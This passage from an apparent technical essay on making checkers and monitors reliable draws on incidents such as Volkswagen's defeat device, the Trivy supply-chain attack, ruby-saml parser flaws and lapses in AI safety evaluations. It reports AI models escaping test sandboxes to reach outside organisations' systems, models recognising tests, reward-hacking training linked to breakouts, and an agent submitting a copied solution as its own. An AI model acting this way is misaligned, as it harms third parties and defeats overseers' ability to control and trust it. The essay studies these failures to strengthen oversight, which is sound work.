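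A later incident involved a checker for AI outputs, the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models. Customers rely on it to stop harmful content. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change on 27 February 2026 caused the filter to lose capacity when it received certain requests, and customers got errors for nearly two hours. Google doesn't say whether the models could have answered without the filter, but the errors suggest that the system failed closed.

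That seems reasonable for a filter against dangerous content, because nobody can withdraw a harmful answer once someone has read it, and most customers can repeat a request later. But it makes every Gemini customer depend on the filter's capacity. Only some requests triggered the problem, which may be why Google didn't find it before the change went live. Google reversed the change, added capacity, and made validation mandatory in future rollouts.

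### Google Cloud: a power monitor with misplaced sensors

A monitor can also fail because its sensors are in the wrong place. At one of Google's British data centres, a controller monitors the incoming electricity and should start the generators when the supply fails. Batteries keep the computers running for about five minutes in the meantime.

The building had two supply cables, each with a circuit breaker where it entered. In October 2026 staff had opened one breaker for repairs, so the building was running on only the other cable when that cable failed. The disconnected cable was still live up to its open breaker, and the controller's sensors were on the live side. The controller therefore detected a healthy supply and never started the generators, even though no electricity was reaching the building. When staff tried to transfer the load remotely, the controller blocked that for the same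 reason. The disruption to customers lasted just over six hours.

The site had a second controller in case the first one failed. It ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so it produced the same error. Such a backup protects against a broken controller but not a design error.

While both breakers were closed, voltage at the sensors normally meant that the building had power, so the fault probably had no effect until someone opened a breaker. A routine generator test six days earlier had led to the repairs but had not revealed the fault. The controller now checks the position of each breaker as well as the voltage. Google Cloud reports that staff have since tested a complete transfer to the generators and that engineers are checking similar sites.

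### Llama 4: a ranking of a different version

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. LMArena is a public ranking based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. Developers and customers rely on it to judge how well people like the models they can use, although it doesn't pass or fail a model.

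Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had customised the version of Llama 4 in the LMArena ranking to appeal to human voters, and that it came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The votes may have been accurate, but they were for a different version from the one Meta had released.

LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The entry's name included the word "Experimental", but nothing indicated that the score didn't apply to the downloadable model. More votes wouldn't have exposed the problem, because voting can't establish whether the tested and downloadable versions are the same.

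LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in them. LMArena also added the released version, which ranked below several older models, and changed its policies. It said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

People can reasonably disagree about how much Meta is to blame, since it had labelled the entry and broken no explicit rule. Either way, the score was misleading for anyone choosing a model. When anyone can download a model, the operator of a ranking can avoid this problem by running the published copy itself and recording its digest. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture involved an outdated checker rather than the wrong version of the object being checked.

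### Volkswagen: a car that recognised the test

A test of the right object can also mislead if the object behaves differently during the test. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), based on the manufacturer's assurance that the car meets emission limits. Buyers and regulators relied on laboratory tests to show that cars would also meet those limits on the road.

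EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in about 590,000 model year 2009 to 2016 diesel vehicles that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars with smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with larger engines emitted up to nine times the permitted amount.

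The official test followed a fixed procedure. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognized the test from readings, such as the position of the steering wheel, that "precisely track" the federal procedure. Repeating the test or measuring the exhaust more accurately would still have produced a passing result. The error was exploitable, in the sense used for other checkers, and Volkswagen's engineers deliberately exploited it.

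People outside the certification system exposed the problem. Results from a team at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental group, raised doubts about the cars' emissions. The EPA and California's regulator, CARB, then investigated and demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained the software, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts.

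A week after sending Volkswagen a violation notice, the EPA announced that its compliance checks would include screening for software that detects emissions tests. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and regulators approved modifications for many of the cars. AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

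### AI companies: test environments that didn't contain the models

AI companies test whether their models can attack computer systems, often with the usual safeguards switched off to measure what a model can do. They rely on a sandbox to keep the model away from real systems, and the sandbox's boundary is the enforcement point.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them, and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a misconfigured environment left internet access unblocked.

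Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, each believed that the environment had no internet access, and the models were told the same. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The earliest incident occurred in April, but Anthropic didn't find it until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either.

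Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests, added further layers, and now asks its partners to do the same:

- **Before a test**, evaluators verify that the sandbox is sealed. They also have the model look for weaknesses in it, under close supervision and without internet access.
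- **In the task itself**, evaluators state which targets and actions the model may use. They phrase limits as instructions, because a statement such as "you have no internet access" can be false. They also confirm that the task has a solution, since models often look for other routes when it doesn't.
- **During a test**, a monitor compares the model's actions with the permitted scope. If the model goes outside it, the monitor ends the test and alerts a person.

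Anthropic's classifier for this purpose blocks an action before it runs. Monitoring matters even when the configuration is right. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of the same models had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access, so sealing the sandbox more tightly wouldn't have helped.

An alarm also has to lead to action. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

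Faulty graders may also have contributed to the incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model misbehaved less before this training. The result makes the link plausible, but it doesn't show that rewards for cheating caused the real incidents. Anthropic has since said that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Those audits now include a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

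### Anthropic: classifiers switched off for contractors

In another of Anthropic's disclosures, people thought a checker was running when it wasn't. The company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026), which quotes Anthropic's risk report, says that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

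A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of suspicious exchanges, so the lack of alarms looked the same as a lack of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, didn't include these platforms as a source of risk, so it gave the company no reason to look for the gap.

After Anthropic discovered the gap, it used a model to search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people were deliberately testing a model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

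That is reassuring about the transcripts that staff read, but less so about the millions that the model didn't flag, because The Next Web's account mentions no sample of those. Without one, nobody can estimate the searching model's own β. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still changed its February assessment of the risk its models pose from "very low" to "low".

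### Failure rates and unnoticed cases

None of these reports gives a failure rate. In its analysis, CrowdStrike doesn't say how many rule files its validator judged correctly, or how many faulty ones it accepted without anyone noticing. In Anthropic's review, six of the 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. Isolation could have failed more often than that, because a model could have had an open route to the internet and never used it. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations, it found several other misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

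The incidents that people hear about are also a biased sample, because some failures are much easier to notice than others:

| Failure | Visible effect | Time before the operator or regulator acted |
|---|---|---|
| Google's policy engine crashed | Requests failed | 2 minutes |
| Gemini's safety filter lost capacity | Requests failed | 17 minutes |
| Anthropic's test environment was open to the internet | None that anyone noticed | About 3 months |
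| Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors | None that anyone noticed | About 11 months |
| Volkswagen's software recognised the test | None during certification | About 7 years, from the first sales to the violation notice |

Published incidents therefore probably overstate the share of failures that cause outages and understate the share that are false acceptances or gaps in coverage. People discovered the three silent failures in the table only by looking beyond the checker's verdicts. US Rep. Casar's office made this point about the July incidents in a letter, writing that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

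Operators also decide what to publish. Anthropic asked one of its models to review the risk report, and the model's review criticized the company for removing an incident that the review rated among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without the incident. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's long list of failures may only mean that it looked harder, or disclosed more, than companies with shorter lists.

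## How to confirm that a checker is working

It took 11 months to discover that Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractors. Using a contractor's account to send one message that the classifiers should have blocked could have revealed this on the first day. Operators can test each of the five conditions behind a verdict before an incident exposes a failure, but each condition needs its own procedure.

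### The right version and the right object

To test the first condition, an operator needs a record of what the checker examined, which version of the checker ran and which rules it applied. Names and version numbers aren't enough, because somebody can change what they refer to.

This happened on 19 March 2026 to Trivy, a security scanner that many software projects run automatically. Projects often call it by a version tag, a label that points to a particular copy of the code. An attacker used compromised credentials to redirect nearly all the tags of one Trivy component to malicious code. *trivy supply chain attack*, by Trivy's developer Aqua Security, reports 76 of 77 tags, while Openwall (2026) reports 75 of 76. Projects that requested the same version as the day before received a different program. The Trivy team contained the attack after about three hours.

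A digest would have protected many of these users, because it changes whenever the program does. Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy* lists people who had requested Trivy's packaged images by digest as unaffected. But some people who had pinned the exact code of the redirected component were still affected if that code dated from before 9 April 2025, probably because the older code fetched another component by its tag. A digest therefore has to cover everything the checker loads when it runs, including its rules and settings.

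SLSA, an industry framework for securing how software is built, has a standard format for recording a verdict, called a *verification summary*. An example summary contains the checker's identity and version, the time, the digests of the object and the policy, and the result. The schema requires the checker's identity but not its version, so an organisation that adopts the format should make the version compulsory.

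The record prevents harm only if the enforcement point uses it. Just before acting, the gateway in the deletion example should recompute the object's digest and compare the digests of the engine, rules and settings with an approved list. If any digest differs, the gateway should refuse. This would catch an outdated set of rules, and also a rule left in log-only mode if the digest covered the mode.

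The records need protection too. In a *hash chain*, each record contains the hash of the previous one, so anybody who alters an old record breaks every later link. Nian and colleagues describe a gateway that chains and signs its records. The gateway checks and records a request in 8.3 milliseconds at the median and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, far less than a language model usually takes to respond. But a chain can't reveal an event that the gateway never recorded, and someone could remove the newest records unnoticed unless another party keeps a copy of the latest hash.

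If a checker is a language model on another company's servers, the user can't compute its digest and may know only its name. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* with models that proposed designs for spacecraft controllers. They could fix the exact version of the one model they ran themselves, but for the commercial models they could record only the names and the dates of the calls. An operator who depends on such a model as a checker should repeat the known-bad tests often, because the provider may change the model without changing its name.

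#### Signed build records and hardware attestation

A digest can show that two copies of a program are identical, but not where the program came from. A signed build record adds this information. The service that builds the program signs a statement that names the source code, the build process and the digest of the result. Users can then reject a program that came from anywhere else.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a program is harmless. In the Trivy attack, a compromised service account triggered the project's own release automation, which published a malicious version of the scanner. A signature from that automation would have been valid. The build process fetched the malicious code from outside the project's main source code, so an independent rebuild from the main source would have produced a different program. This comparison works only if building the same source twice gives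 identical files. Jain and colleagues make a similar comparison on a small scale. Their automated tests regenerate five of their formal proofs from archived designs and compare the files byte for byte with a stored list.

Hardware attestation gives evidence of which software a machine has loaded. A security chip hashes each piece of software as the machine starts it, then signs the list of hashes with a key that the software can't read. A gateway can compare this list with the expected one before it relies on a checker running elsewhere. A match doesn't show that the software is correct, that nobody has altered it in memory since it started, or that any action reaches the checker. It covers the checker's rules only if the chip also hashed them. The operator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

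### The information the checker receives

A checker can examine the right object and still read it differently from the program that acts on it. In November 2024 researchers found this fault in ruby-saml, a single sign-on library, and a fixed version came out in March 2025. With single sign-on, an employee logs in once with an identity provider, which then sends each application a signed document naming the employee. The document travels through the employee's own browser, so the application must verify it before trusting the name.

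GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains that ruby-saml used two parsers to verify one document. One step checked the signature on a section containing a hash, and another compared the user's details with a hash. Both steps should have used the same hash, but the parsers could read different parts of the document. An attacker with one genuine signature from an organisation's identity provider could therefore make both steps pass with details the provider had never signed, and log in as any of the organisation's users.

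GitHub concludes that a program should take information only from the exact part it has verified. If the library had read the hash from the section whose signature it had just checked, the attack would have failed even with two parsers. Developers can make this mistake less likely by parsing the input once and having the checker pass the parsed result, instead of the original text, to the program that acts on it. The parser may still make an error, but the checker and the program will both use the same result, so the verdict will at least apply to the action that follows.

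Removing a parser from existing software can be difficult. The first fix to ruby-saml kept both parsers because removing one would have caused compatibility problems for applications that used the library. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (December 2025) reported that an incomplete fix had left versions up to 1.12.4 open to the same kind of attack, although version 1.18.0 was safe. If two parsers have to stay, developers can use differential testing to find inputs that the parsers read differently, and the program can reject any such input. One of the researchers used a fuzzer to help find such a difference, so the library's developers could have used the same method.

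Agreement between parsers doesn't help if the input lacks a field a rule needs. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log omits such a field, nobody can determine from the log whether an action obeyed the rule, however many events it contains. The remedy is to list the fields each rule uses and measure how often each one arrives. In the deletion example, the gateway would count requests involving a record with no category and alert somebody whenever the count rose above zero.

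### The configuration in force

An operator can inspect settings, but a known-bad test gives more direct evidence because it exercises the whole arrangement. The company with the housekeeping agent could run one like this:

1. Create a dummy customer record and a dummy export that differ only in their category.
2. Request the deletion of each one through the agent's usual account and route.
3. Confirm that the engine refuses to delete the customer record, gives the expected reason, and approves deleting the export.
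4. Look in the database to confirm that the customer record is still there and the export is gone.

The test needs the permitted export because an engine that refused everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests. The reason for a refusal matters because an expired password could also cause one. The last step can reveal that an engine is in log-only mode. Toyoda and colleagues likewise used an independent record to confirm refusals.

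Operators should run such tests at start-up, after each change to the software, rules or catalogue, and at random times in service. The gateway should accept no traffic until the start-up tests pass. Tests after a change can reveal a mistake before much traffic has passed. Random tests catch failures that develop in between, and nobody can prepare for these tests. Each rule needs its own test, with specific values in its fields, since CrowdStrike's tests missed a fault because they always allowed any value in the critical field.

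#### A planted false axiom

A program that checks a checker's output also needs a known-bad test, as Jain and colleagues' project shows. Lean verified proofs about the spacecraft controllers, and a separate audit checked that they used only the three standard axioms. The audit originally read the list of axioms from the log that Lean produced while building each file, but code in the file could also write to that log and fake the list. When the researchers had AI agents attack the system, the audit accepted a proof of False.

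The audit now gets the axioms directly from Lean. A checker should never take its evidence from a place where the object being checked can write. The researchers also added a test that plants a false axiom and requires the audit to reject it. This test will fail if somebody accidentally disables the audit. It probably wouldn't have exposed the original weakness, though, because a file that only declared a false axiom would have had an accurate log. Exposing that weakness would take a second test, with a forged list of axioms.

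#### Test images in airport screening

Airports have used known-bad tests in live service for decades, although the checkers there are people. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When the screener notices a threat and presses a button, the system reveals whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image.

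*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had almost 50% higher odds of detecting the real item in a covert test.

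However, the scores were too optimistic as a measure of β. Screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for inserted images. The researchers warn that a screener who detects 90% of test images shouldn't be expected to detect 90% of actual threats. Inserted images are therefore more useful for comparing screeners or noticing a decline than for estimating how many real threats get through.

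The tests also became less informative with time. In the first half-year, about 93 images per screener were enough for a score with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the eighth half-year, this took 189 images. Detection rates had risen towards the maximum, so the scores no longer separated screeners as well. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%. Known-bad tests for software checkers also need replacing, since developers can tune a checker to a fixed set of tests just as they can tune a program analyser to a benchmark.

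### Actions that bypass the enforcement point

A known-bad test sent through the gateway can't reveal that an agent has another way into the database. An operator can look for actions that bypassed the gateway by comparing the checker's verdicts with an independent record of what happened, such as the database's own log in the deletion example.

The company has to match each deletion with a verdict, for example by giving every approval a number that the database stores with the deletion. Comparing only the totals can miss unapproved deletions. Suppose the gateway approved 10,000 record deletions in a day, but 60 of them failed and 60 others went ahead without approval. The database would still have deleted 10,000 records, so the totals would agree. Matching would show that 9,940 of the 10,000 deletions had approval, so coverage was 99.4%, and would identify the 60 that somebody needs to investigate.

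The comparison has to count the same thing on both sides, because one verdict may cover a batch of records. Requests in progress at midnight may appear under different dates in the two logs. Most importantly, the second log has to come from a source that the agent and the gateway can't alter. It covers only what that source can observe, so the database's log would not include files that the agent deleted elsewhere.

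The same method can expose unauthorised software. Three days after the first attack on Trivy, two more malicious versions appeared on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software. According to Openwall, neither had a corresponding release in the project's GitHub repository. Anyone who regularly compared the versions on the two sites could have noticed the mismatch without examining the programs.

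Missing records are harder to interpret when nobody knows how many there should be. Nian and colleagues point out that a log without an approval step may mean either that no approval took place or that nobody recorded it. They suggest recording when each phase of a task starts and ends. Numbering the records in sequence also helps, because a gap in the numbers reveals a lost record.

Reconciliation finds a bypass only after the action has happened, so the company still needs the barrier around the database to prevent deletions it can't reverse. It can use reconciliation to test that barrier.

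### Silence and "could not check"

When a monitor raises no alarm, either nothing bad has happened or the monitor has stopped working. A *heartbeat* helps distinguish the two. The monitor sends a short message at fixed intervals, and a separate program alerts someone if a message doesn't arrive.

A basic heartbeat shows only that the monitor can still send messages. It is more useful if each message also includes the digest of the current rules, the number of items checked since the last message, and the result of the latest known-bad test. An operator can then set an alarm that fires if traffic continues but the number of checked items falls to zero. That count could have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

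The program that waits for heartbeats must not depend on the system it monitors, or one outage may disable both, as happened to some of Google Cloud's customers. The program can also fail on its own, so a simple precaution is to stop the heartbeat deliberately from time to time and confirm that the alarm reaches a person who responds.

A checker also needs a way to report that it couldn't reach a verdict on an input. Nian and colleagues use three outcomes for each rule: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. If the only outcomes are "pass" and "fail", a programmer has to put timeouts, parsing errors and missing fields under one of them, and the logs then don't show how often they occur.

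The third outcome, "could not check", must also be hard for the calling program to ignore. In ruby-saml, one parser put its errors in a list instead of interrupting the program, and the library didn't read that list. According to GitHub, refusing documents with parsing errors would have stopped at least one of the working attacks but wouldn't have fixed the underlying fault. For irreversible actions, the enforcement point should treat "could not check" as a refusal. Operators should investigate a sudden rise in such results, because an attacker may be causing them.

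### How often to test

Engineers in chemical plants have a similar problem with emergency shut-off valves. A valve may stay open for years, so nobody notices that it has jammed until an emergency. The engineers close it at regular intervals to confirm that it still works, which they call a *proof test*. (The name has nothing to do with mathematical proof.)

Let λ be the rate of failures that nobody would notice without a test, and *T* the time between tests. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability that the valve has failed by time *t* after a successful test is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). This is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. It rises from zero just after one test to about λ*T* just before the next, so its average is half of that:

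average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T* / 2

For a checker with 0.1 such failures a year, the formula gives these averages:

| Time between tests | Calculation | Chance that the checker is not working when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.1 × 1 / 2 | 0.05 |
| One month | 0.1 × (1/12) / 2 | about 0.004 |

With yearly tests, there is a 5% chance that the checker is out of order when a forbidden action arrives at a random time. This risk is in addition to the errors that a working checker makes. An operator can estimate λ by dividing the number of hidden failures found by the years of operation, combined across similar checkers if there are several.

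The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Failures occur at a constant rate, and λ*T* is much less than 1.
- Each test finds every failure that matters.
- Testing and repair take almost no time, and the repaired checker works as well as before.
- Forbidden actions arrive at times unrelated to the failures.

The first assumption often fails for software, because many software failures come from updates and changed settings rather than wear. Testing after every change is therefore more useful than the formula suggests. The last assumption fails if attackers can tell when the checker is down, because they can wait until then to attack. The average then understates the danger, so the operator needs to focus on how long any single failure can last.

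The second assumption probably matters most. Suppose the tests can find only a fraction *q* of failures, and the rest remain until a complete overhaul every *L* years. The average becomes:

*q*λ*T* / 2 + (1 − *q*)λ*L* / 2

If *q* is 90% and *L* is five years, monthly tests give 0.004 + 0.025, or about 0.029, which is seven times the figure for perfect tests. Daily tests would only reduce it to about 0.025, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures that the tests can't find. So once tests are fairly frequent, adding different kinds of test helps more than repeating the same ones.

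### Tests that differ from real violations

Known-bad tests can miss failures because they don't resemble real violations. Some inserted X-ray images look artificial, as an item may appear to pass through a solid object or lie at an odd angle to everything around it. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured the effect of these flaws by giving 83 professional screeners a simulated screening task with 600 test images from an airport.

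Screeners detected threats more easily when they were at odd angles, but not when they seemed to pass through objects. Almost one image in six had an odd angle. The researchers estimate that without this clue the airport's miss rate on test images would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. In Buser and colleagues' covert tests, screeners missed 21% of real items. If the two sets of results are comparable, most of the gap between 11.7% and 21% must have other causes, such as the places where people hide real items. Making test images look more natural would help, but covert tests would still be necessary.

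Operators can make known-bad tests for software more realistic by building them from past incidents or by changing one detail of a genuine request. They should also include violations with several steps, because testing a single forbidden request can't show whether a harmful combination of steps gets through.

The system being tested must also have no access to the tests. In an early run of Jain and colleagues' project, an AI agent that was supposed to design a controller found an earlier solution in the project's files and submitted it as its own. The checker correctly confirmed that the design was sound, but the result overstated the agent's ability. After the researchers hid the files, the agent's best result was 2.6 times worse. They now also compare each submission with earlier solutions, although this finds only exact copies. Similarly, an agent that could read a collection of known-bad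 tests could learn to avoid only those cases.

A checker may also treat tests differently from real traffic, even if nobody intends it to. A developer may exempt test accounts from a slow check, or a gateway may send test requests to a separate copy of the engine with its own settings. A language model used as a monitor may recognise an artificial scenario and examine it more carefully than an ordinary one. In each case the test results are accurate but don't apply to real traffic, much as Volkswagen's laboratory results didn't apply to the road.

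Operators can reduce this risk by sending tests through ordinary accounts, on the usual route and at random times, and by having someone other than the checker's developers write them. They can also have people examine a random sample of the real actions the checker approved. If the sample contains a kind of violation the checker always refuses in tests, the operator should find out how the tests differ from the real cases. Such an audit can be slow when violations are rare, but it can find violations that nobody thought to test for.

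## How much assurance to demand

Audits, known-bad tests and heartbeats all cost money, and none of them eliminates the risk. To decide how much to spend, a checker's owner needs to estimate how many violations get through, how much harm each one does, and which repair would prevent the most harm.

### Counting the harms that get through

The formula 1 − *c*(1 − β) gives the share of violations that get past a checker with coverage *c* and false-acceptance rate β, provided that the checker never goes down. A real checker works only for a share *a* of the time, called its availability. If the system fails open, violations also get through while the checker is down, so the formula becomes:

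share of violations that get through = 1 − *c* × *a* × (1 − β)

Suppose the company's housekeeping agent attempts a million actions a year, and 100 of them would do harm. Coverage is 90%, availability is 99% and β is 5%. The system stops 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 85%, of the harmful actions, so about 15 get through. Ten of these bypass the gateway, one arrives while the engine is down, and the engine wrongly approves the other four or five.

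A perfect engine with the same coverage and availability would still let about 11 through. If each harm costs the company $10,000, the possible improvements are worth these amounts:

| Improvement | Harmful actions that get through each year | Value of the improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | |
| The engine is never down | 14.5 | $9,000 |
| β falls from 5% to 2.5% | 13.1 | $22,000 |
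| The engine makes no false acceptances | 10.9 | $45,000 |
| Coverage rises from 90% to 99% | 6.9 | $85,000 |

The company should therefore work on coverage first. Once coverage reaches 99%, the engine's mistakes account for about five of the seven remaining harms, and improving the engine becomes the best investment.

The owner can also start from the share of harms the company will tolerate, *t*. β can then be at most 1 − (1 − *t*) / (*c* × *a*). If the company tolerates ten harms in 100, the limit on β is negative at the present coverage, so no engine is good enough. At 99% coverage, the limit is about 8%, and the company could keep its current engine.

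Stopping harmless actions costs money too. Suppose a stricter threshold would halve β but raise the rate of false rejection, α, by one percentage point. It would prevent about two harms a year, saving $22,000, but stop about 8,900 more harmless requests. It is worthwhile only if each false rejection costs less than $2.50. Failing closed during outages would prevent about one harm and delay about 9,000 harmless requests, so it is worthwhile if each delay costs less than about 95 cents. A delay seems likely to cost less than that for a clean-up job that can run again later.

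Harmful actions are so rare here that most alarms would be false even with a good monitor. With an α of 1%, the company would get about 8,900 false alarms a year and 85 real ones. When only about one alarm in a hundred is real, reviewers may start to dismiss them all, as some of Anthropic's staff dismissed correct warnings.

The calculation depends on estimates, and coverage is usually the hardest to estimate because nobody can count actions on an unlisted path. If the company knows only that coverage is between 80% and 95%, the number of harms could range from 11 to 25. The average cost can also be misleading, because losing one record that a backup can restore is a nuisance, while sending the whole customer list to an outsider could ruin the company. The owner should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of harm.

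### Repeated attempts

Even a small β adds up over repeated attempts. An agent that makes *k* independent attempts has a 1 − (1 − β)^*k* chance of at least one success, which is 63% for 100 attempts at a β of 1%. Ray also gives a formula for an agent that breaks rules only occasionally. If each of *H* requests has a probability *q* of being a violation, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*. With 1,000 requests, a *q* of 1% and a β of 1%, that chance is about 10%.

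Real attempts are seldom independent. If a checker always gives the same verdict on the same request, sending that request 100 times achieves no more than sending it once. An agent that varies its requests has a better chance, especially if it finds an exploitable error. An owner who doesn't want to assume independence can divide the tolerable risk by the number of attempts. To keep the chance of any success at or below 5% over 100 attempts, β must be at most 0.05% per attempt. Ray's proof of this rule doesn't require the attempts to be independent.

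Limiting the attempts is often easier. If the gateway suspends an agent after its third refusal, an agent that only attempts violations has a 3% chance of success at a β of 1%. However, an honest agent that makes 100 harmless requests has an 8% chance of suspension if α is also 1%. Suspending after the first refusal would raise that to 63%.

Generating AI answers until one passes creates the same problem. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 100, and the checker passes every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. On average, about two of every 100 answers pass, one correct and one wrong. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but about half of what passes is still wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that such a checker caps the accuracy this method can reach. The cap depends on how the checker performs when β is close to zero, and measurements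 with few attempts can't predict it.

### How many tests a claimed rate needs

A checker with a β of 0.1% refuses *n* independent bad inputs in a row with probability 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. If a checker refuses all of 3,000 independent, representative bad inputs, its β is therefore below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, if it misses none of *n* such inputs, the 95% upper limit on β is about 3/*n*.

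If the checker misses once, the owner needs about 4,700 tests in total to support the same limit of 0.1%, and if it misses twice, about 6,300. If the developers fix the fault that caused a miss, the earlier results apply only to the old version. Rerunning those tests on the new version is worthwhile, but the developers have now seen them, so passing them all is weaker evidence than passing 3,000 new ones.

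The company can't get this evidence from ordinary traffic, because with 100 harmful actions a year it would have to wait more than 30 years. It has to write known-bad tests, which probably differ from real violations, as the X-ray images of weapons did. Many of the tests will also resemble one another. A common approximation for the number of independent tests in a group of *m* is:

effective number = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

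Here ρ is the correlation between the results. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight variants of one test count as fewer than two independent tests. If the company wrote eight variants of each of 375 forbidden requests, its 3,000 tests would count as roughly 640 independent ones, and the limit on β would be about 0.5%.

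Testing alone can't show that a system meets the lowest failure-rate targets. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and by the same rule, demonstrating that would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure. Engineers therefore combine tests with evidence about the system's design and development.

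### Why two checkers rarely multiply their error rates

Two checkers that each miss 5% of violations will together miss more than 0.25%, the rate expected if their errors were independent. Some violations are harder to recognise than others, so the checkers tend to miss the same ones, even if their development teams never meet.

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee expressed this mathematically for programs written separately to the same specification. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

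For example, suppose 90% of violations are easy and 10% are hard, and a typical checker misses 1% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones. Its β is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41%, or 5%. Two such checkers both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.7%, of violations, which is nearly seven times the 0.25% they would both miss if their errors were independent.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions to one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

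AI judges have this problem too, perhaps because developers train them on similar material. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges carry about two effective votes, so using all nine provides about as much information as using two independent judges. By the formula above, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44.

Two checkers can also do better than independent ones if they miss different things. Ray cites a bound under which the combined β of two checkers at 5% each can be as low as zero. An owner should therefore choose a second checker that catches what the first one misses, for instance a network barrier behind a gateway that reads requests. Running both on the same known-bad tests shows how often they miss the same ones. In 1,000 tests, independent checkers at 5% would both miss two or three, while the pair in the example would both miss about 17. These tests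 measure only accidental failures, and somebody can also combine unrelated faults on purpose, as Kumar did with those in nanoda and the Lean kernel.

### A second checker that may be perfect

In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. They considered a complicated first channel, whose failure rate engineers can estimate by testing, and a second channel so simple that it may have no faults at all. Their paper calls the second channel "possibly perfect". Engineers estimate the probability *p* that it isn't perfect, and then:

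chance that both miss a random violation ≤ β of the first × *p*

The multiplication works because *p* concerns whether the second checker has a fault. That was settled before any request arrived, so it can't depend on which requests the first checker is likely to get wrong. The inequality also allows for the worst case, in which a faulty second checker misses everything the first one misses.

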